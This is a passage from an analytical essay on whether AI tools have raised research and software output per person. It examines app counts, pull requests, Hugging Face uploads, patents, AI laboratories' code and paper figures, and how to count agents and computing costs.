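A release can still go unused, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps and their users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled, new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change. But the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months didn't rise on any of the platforms with usage data. The study measured use by ratings on iPhones and by downloads elsewhere.

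The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't serving even small groups of users better. That goes a little too far, because the number of successful apps can rise while the success rate falls. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings rises by a third. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them. The same uncertainty applies to research papers, which compete for a limited number of readers.

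Release counts also depend on publishing habits, which change over time. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT had about 13 releases in their first year, up from six for packages created in 2014. But the rate had already reached ten by 2019. The article suggests that developers had adopted services that test and publish new versions automatically, which would raise releases per developer even if they wrote no more code.

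Another large study found a much smaller effect on coding itself. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% figure seems to describe programmers in general, including light users, whereas Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted a particular tool. The study also came out in January 2026, too early to capture much of the effect of the newest agents.

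### A company that set out to double its output

The largest gain at a single organisation comes from a business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

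The number of pull requests opened per active developer, whether merged or not, rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none that month, rose 2.31-fold.

AI probably accounts for only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. Much of that comes from an association between output and accumulated use, and productive people may accumulate use faster. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate the effect because it builds up slowly.

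Developers don't seem to have raised their counts by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as people can when a count becomes a target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and output rose when each developer started using AI, with only a small change at the date of the announcement. Developers also worked slightly longer, but He and colleagues estimate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

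Quality is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that colleagues merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (a revert) stayed about flat. But the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when an AI system does more of the checking. Revert rates also miss problems that emerge slowly, such as code that nobody will understand in a year.

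The gain was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Output per developer doesn't account for these costs, just as output per researcher doesn't account for the cost of computing.

He and his colleagues advise reading their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company had unusually favourable conditions, with no limit on AI spending and many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance.

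Applying the result to research would require a further assumption. A software company usually knows what a feature should do before anyone builds it, and tests can show whether it works. A researcher can write flawless code for an experiment and still have to wait a week for the chips to run it, or learn that her idea was wrong. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects but made no substantial progress on the research questions. An increase in merged code is good evidence that programming has become faster, but programming is only one source of delay in machine learning research.

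The two studies also disagree about why gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release and found that their output climbed once Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. They credit the model more than practice. The study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but when the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. They conclude that their data can't separate better models from everything else that was changing at the company, which makes their count of code a poor gauge of how much each new model contributes.

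### Code that accompanies research

The closest figures for machine learning code come from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined the public AI repositories of 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI-written code. This is a minimum, because a programmer can submit AI-written code under her own name without leaving a trace. The figure also covers only public code, and most code written inside AI companies never becomes public.

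The study measured human attention rather than output per person, so its figures don't show whether contributors completed more research. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few very active people may have produced it.

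Code attached to papers is a more direct sign of research output, because it accompanies a finished study. In Brand's sample of arXiv papers, the share with a link to a code repository kept rising at the same pace after ChatGPT's release as before. The rise was clearest in computer science and the natural sciences. Brand counted links to GitHub and eight other kinds of site that host code or data. He had expected AI to make code so much easier to prepare that the change would be obvious, and he calls the result "pretty shocking".

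A GitHub link in a paper is only a rough sign that its authors released code, since the link may point to somebody else's software. Papers with a GitHub link contain about 1.5 of them on average, and Brand suspects many false positives. These errors wouldn't hide a sudden jump unless the error rate changed at the same time. Researchers could also be releasing more code in each repository, so Brand compared file sizes, but they vary too much to show a trend. The data end in 2025, before most researchers could have published work done with the latest agents.

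The share is also a rate per paper. If a researcher doubled her papers and released code with the same proportion of them, her code releases would double and the share would stay flat. Brand's result therefore shows that papers haven't become more likely to come with code than the old trend implied, but researchers could still be releasing more code.

### Models and datasets on Hugging Face

Researchers also release trained models and datasets, mostly on the site Hugging Face. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the site took more than 1,000 days from the start of tracking in March 2022 to reach its first million models, and 335 days to add the second million. The number of users was growing too, which could explain some of the acceleration. Hugging Face (2026) reports that users, models and datasets all nearly doubled in 2025, to 13 million users,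 over two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets.

Hugging Face has about 0.15 models per user, and that ratio barely changed over the year. It is a bad measure of productivity because many users only download models. It would be better to divide by the number of accounts that uploaded something that year, but Hugging Face's report doesn't include that number.

The numerator is just as hard to interpret, because many uploads are versions of somebody else's model. Some are fine-tuned, meaning that a developer has trained an existing model a little further on new data. Others are quantized, meaning that the model's numbers are stored less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A script can produce several quantized copies of a new model within hours. In a later report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese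 company Alibaba's model family, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day in the first seven months of 2026. One of the largest sources of derived models is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

Release policy affects the count as well. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, says it publishes more new items a year than any other organisation on Hugging Face's list. It releases intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, along with data and evaluations. These help other researchers, but if a laboratory uploads one final model and 20 checkpoints, a single training run counts as 21 models. A company that starts releasing work it used to keep private will also appear more productive. The Chinese company Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, after the success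 of DeepSeek's open model R1 encouraged Chinese companies to publish their own models.

The number of datasets can grow even faster for reasons unrelated to research speed. Hugging Face had 1,145 robotics datasets in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, a 24-fold increase. The site's free robotics toolkit became popular over the same period, and many of the new datasets are probably recordings that its users uploaded.

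Leaving out derived models and counting each training run once would remove many of these distortions. Download counts could serve as a rough check on the rest, since about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 receive 49.6% of all downloads. But download counts are skewed towards small models and those that automated systems fetch repeatedly. Like counting the most cited 1% of papers, ranking models by downloads also can't show whether the whole field has sped up.

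### Patents per inventor

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description of how it works. Each application names its inventors, so analysts can calculate patents per inventor just as they calculate papers per author, with full or fractional counting.

Patents per inventor cannot yet show whether recent AI tools, such as the agents of late 2025, made machine learning researchers faster. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so in October 2026 the public record is close to complete only for applications first filed by about April 2025. If a researcher used one of those agents to develop an invention and filed in January 2026, the application would normally appear around July 2027.

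Granted patents take even longer to appear, because examination often lasts two years or more. In charts arranged by filing date, output also appears to fall in the most recent period because most of those applications are still secret. In the United States, applicants who don't plan to file abroad can keep an application secret until the patent office grants a patent, so counts for older years can be incomplete too.

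Patent data for the early chatbot years are now available, but patents per inventor still reflect legal strategy as much as research. One invention can lead to applications in several countries, or to several related patents in one country. Analysts can group these into families and count each family once. They can't easily correct for patents that companies file mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, or for language models making applications cheaper to draft.

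Machine learning researchers also patent very unevenly. Mathematical methods as such are difficult to patent in the United States and Europe, so an improved training method may not qualify unless the applicant ties it to a technical use. Many researchers publish their methods freely. Companies can instead keep a method secret, especially when a competitor's use of it would be hard to detect. Two laboratories with the same number of researchers and equally good ideas could therefore have very different numbers of patents per head, and either could raise its figure by hiring more patent lawyers.

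Inventorship rules also make patents per inventor harder to interpret. US law allows only people to be inventors, and in November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. If a person conceives an invention with a model's help, only the person is named as the inventor. Replacing one of two human inventors with an AI agent would therefore double the patents per inventor on that project, even if the work took just as long.

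## What can output per employee at AI laboratories show?

If AI tools speed up machine learning research, the effect should appear first at the companies that build these tools, where researchers can use a new model before anyone outside. But papers per employee is a poor measure of the effect there, because the companies decide which papers to publish and their headcounts include salespeople as well as researchers.

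### What the companies publish

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. (The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind most current language models.)

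The withheld papers aren't a random sample. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse or which exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. All of this comes from one newspaper story that relies on unnamed sources and doesn't give the number of papers withheld.

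An embargo can distort output per employee even if it only delays papers. Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 papers a year, evenly spread, and half of them are strategic. If a six-month embargo on strategic papers starts in January, 25 papers are published the next year instead. The laboratory publishes 75 papers in the first year and 100 in the second, so output per employee falls by a quarter and then rises by a third, with no change in the research.

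Companies can also leave details out of the papers they publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 counts as one paper, even though it left out the model's size, its training data and how the company trained it.

### Who counts as an employee

The best recent headcount for a leading laboratory comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, filed on 26 October. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing CNBC, gives 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Anthropic would have had to publish 5.6 times as many papers to keep papers per employee constant, even if most of the new staff worked in sales or operations.

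Companies seldom disclose how many of their employees do research. Figures for total staff are also incomplete, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, assembles its counts for OpenAI and Anthropic from company disclosures and press reports. No leading laboratory appears to publish a yearly count of its papers with a matching count of researchers, so a reliable figure for papers per researcher isn't available for even two of them.

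If such data existed, the ratio would be the product of three things:

papers per employee = researchers per employee × studies per researcher × share of studies published

A hypothetical laboratory shows how the ratio can fall while research speeds up:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Researchers | 400 | 1,000 |
| Studies finished per researcher | 1 | 2 |
| Share of studies published | 50% | 20% |
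| Papers published | 200 | 400 |
| Papers per employee | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Papers per researcher | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Each researcher finishes twice as many studies, but papers per employee fall by 60%. Dividing by researchers alone would still understate the gain, because the company now leaves most of its results unpublished.

The date of the headcount also matters when a company grows this quickly. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee over the last 12 months as $6.6 million. Multiplying that by the final headcount of 5,300 gives about $35 billion, which fits Anthropic's $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 plus a much smaller quarter before that. The company therefore seems to have divided by its final headcount. If its staff grew at a steady percentage rate, the average headcount over those 12 months was about 3,400,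 and revenue per employee would be over $10 million. Dividing papers by the final headcount would understate output per employee even more, since many papers report work that began when the company was smaller still.

### Code written by Claude

Laboratories can count output that outsiders never see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025.

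A share written by AI isn't a gain in output per person. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day by herself. AI writes 80% of her code in every row of this table:

| Lines she writes | Lines AI writes | Total | Change in her output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | −50% |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | None |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | +400% |

The share also depends on what counts as code. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude, whereas its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* drew the same distinction when it examined an earlier claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It estimated that AI was then writing about 50% of merged code, and probably closer to 90% of all code that was even slightly useful, including single-use scripts.

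Anthropic also gives a figure per engineer, which is closer to output per researcher. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

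Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a much larger figure from the prospectus, with code contributed per engineer in the three months to 30 September at more than 45 times the 2024 level. It also reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September. Taken at face value, the 45-fold figure means that output per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

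A change in what Anthropic counted may explain part of that jump. The June figure is for code merged by a typical engineer, while the prospectus gives an average for code "contributed". A few engineers who run large numbers of agents could raise the average a lot without changing the typical figure. Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

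The prospectus's two code figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 90% of 45 times as much code, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire 2024 output, even though engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. For the remainder to match the 2024 level, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. It could be that high, since the company says only "more than 90%", or the two figures may use different units. Much of the remainder may not be handwritten either. In its June account, Anthropic explains that the lines it can't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code, and that its tracing has gaps.

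In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The median estimate is only half the growth in lines of code, although the respondents weren't the same group as the engineers whose code the company counted.

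Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presumably valued the fixes at less than four years of an engineer's salary, since it had left the job undone when it would have cost that much.

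### Has the research itself sped up?

Anthropic's assessment of its pace of research is more modest than its code counts would suggest. By July 2026, its typical engineer was already merging eight times as much code as in 2024. Yet in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model isn't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and doesn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

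These findings are compatible if writing code was only one of the things holding research back. Even if the pace of research had doubled, the increase would be far smaller than the eightfold rise in code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as He and colleagues also found at a business software company. Anthropic also reports that its employees now have far more ideas for projects than it can pursue, and more code doesn't relieve either problem.

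The July assessment is also self-reported, and it came before most of the quarter with the 45-fold figure. In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development", but that statement includes no figure for the acceleration.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, equal to about 9% of the number of mathematics papers that Contaldi counted on arXiv for all of September. If OpenAI counted the manuscripts as its own papers, its output per employee would have jumped that day.

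The date of that jump depends on when OpenAI chose to publish. The company had announced in September that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without naming them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI also put the manuscripts on GitHub, so a count of arXiv papers would miss them. Under arXiv's new limit of two papers a month, one person would have needed about 30 years to submit all 722.

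The size of the jump depends on the unit counted. OpenAI groups the manuscripts into 372 "result families", and counting families instead of manuscripts roughly halves the total. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company published the results it considered significant enough. International Business Times Australia reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If every attempt took that much, including the failures, the project used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family.

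Checking of the manuscripts is still at an early stage. OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts that remained after early withdrawals, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Passing that check is strong evidence that the proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and decide whether the result matters.

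On 7 October, within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites Retraction Watch. The company also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts make up only 2.4% of the release, but few people had had time to read the rest, so the final share with errors could be much higher.

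A correct proof may still be of little use to other mathematicians. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A result can also be less original than it looks. Scientific American reports that, according to experts who closely read an earlier OpenAI release, two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

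No complete independent check of the 722 manuscripts appears to be public. If an expert needed a week to check each of the 419 without a formalised main result, checking them all would take one person about nine years. Mathematicians outside OpenAI would do much of this work, and they wouldn't be counted in the denominator of papers per OpenAI employee.

### What to divide by when agents do the work

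Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents, nearly six per employee, were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude also "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. This is another share of work, so it doesn't measure the gain in output. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard method for such ratings and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI work.

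Adding the agents to the headcount wouldn't help, because an agent isn't a fixed amount of labour. A company can give a job to one agent for ten hours or split it among ten agents for an hour each. The work and the cost could be the same, but the number of agents would differ by a factor of ten.

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Two researchers and a team of Claude-powered agents worked on the problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each team's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, the researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The comparison below assumes that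 each researcher worked 40 hours and cost $10,000 for the week.

| | Two researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 23% | 97% |
| Hours worked | 80 | 800 |
| Percentage points per 10 hours | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Cost | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Percentage points per $1,000 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

The humans did better per hour of work, and the agents did better per dollar. The table leaves out the researchers' own computing and the time people spent setting up the agents. It also counts every percentage point equally, though the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and the metric. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such metric to work towards and made no substantial progress.

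Cost is probably the best replacement for headcount, because it puts people and computing in the same unit. Economists compare the growth of output with the growth of all inputs, weighted by their share of cost:

growth in productivity = growth in output − (labour's share of cost × growth in labour) − (computing's share of cost × growth in computing)

Suppose a laboratory doubles its output with the same staff but four times as much computing, and computing makes up half of its costs. In logarithms, output grows by 0.69 and computing by 1.39, so productivity grows by 0.69 − 0.5 × 1.39, which is zero. But the laboratory still produces research twice as fast, so total output also matters to anyone mainly interested in the speed of AI progress.

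Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough version of this calculation for code. Rai reports that the monthly value of the company's own Claude use, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its personnel costs in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. If the growth rate was steady and personnel costs rose in line with headcount, the value of Claude use averaged 13 to 24 times personnel costs from July to September. A 45-fold rise in code per engineer would then mean only about a 1.8- to 3.3-fold rise in code per dollar.

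The true gain per dollar could be larger, because customer prices are probably higher than Anthropic's own costs and the personnel figure excludes pay in shares. Some of the Claude use also went into experiments and training data and produced no code. But engineers probably use Claude more than other employees do, which would make the gain smaller.
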